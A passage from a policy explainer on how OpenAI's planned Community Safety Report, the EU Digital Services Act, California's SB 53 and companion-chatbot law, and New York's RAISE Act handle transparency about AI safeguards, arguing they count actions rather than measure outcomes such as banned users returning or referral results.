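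OpenAI's first Community Safety Report may be more useful, because OpenAI has promised that the report will cover how well its safeguards work and include anonymised examples and "relevant data". But Rijo points out that OpenAI hasn't listed the measurements it will publish and will decide for itself which findings are meaningful. A few well-chosen examples would show almost nothing about effectiveness, because any company with hundreds of referrals can find some that went well.

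The first report may also come too early to show some outcomes, because some of the people in it will have been banned or referred only weeks before the period it covers ends. OpenAI plans an update every six months. It could use each one to revisit older cases and report how many people had returned, how many referrals had led to an arrest, treatment or nothing, and how many had turned out to be mistakes.

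The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish regular reports on how they moderate content, but these mostly cover the services' activity rather than its effects. OpenAI's 2025 report covers government orders, complaints about illegal content and moderation on its own initiative. The year before, OpenAI listed actions ranging from closing an account for serious violations to disabling a link to a shared conversation. Counting such actions can't show whether any of them prevented harm.

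The Act's stricter tier would help researchers much more. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the serious risks their services create, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (Williams and Meijer, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million such users, but in April the European Commission was still deciding how the law applied. If the stricter tier covers only the search feature, researchers may not get the data they need on violent conversations.

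California's and New York's laws focus on much larger disasters. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. It defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a shooting like the one at Tumbler Ridge would fall well below the threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law requires a company to publish how many banned users return or what happens to the people it refers.

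California's law on companion chatbots comes closer to measuring everyday harm. From July 2027, operators must tell the state each year how many times they directed users to a crisis service, but they don't have to find out whether anyone called.
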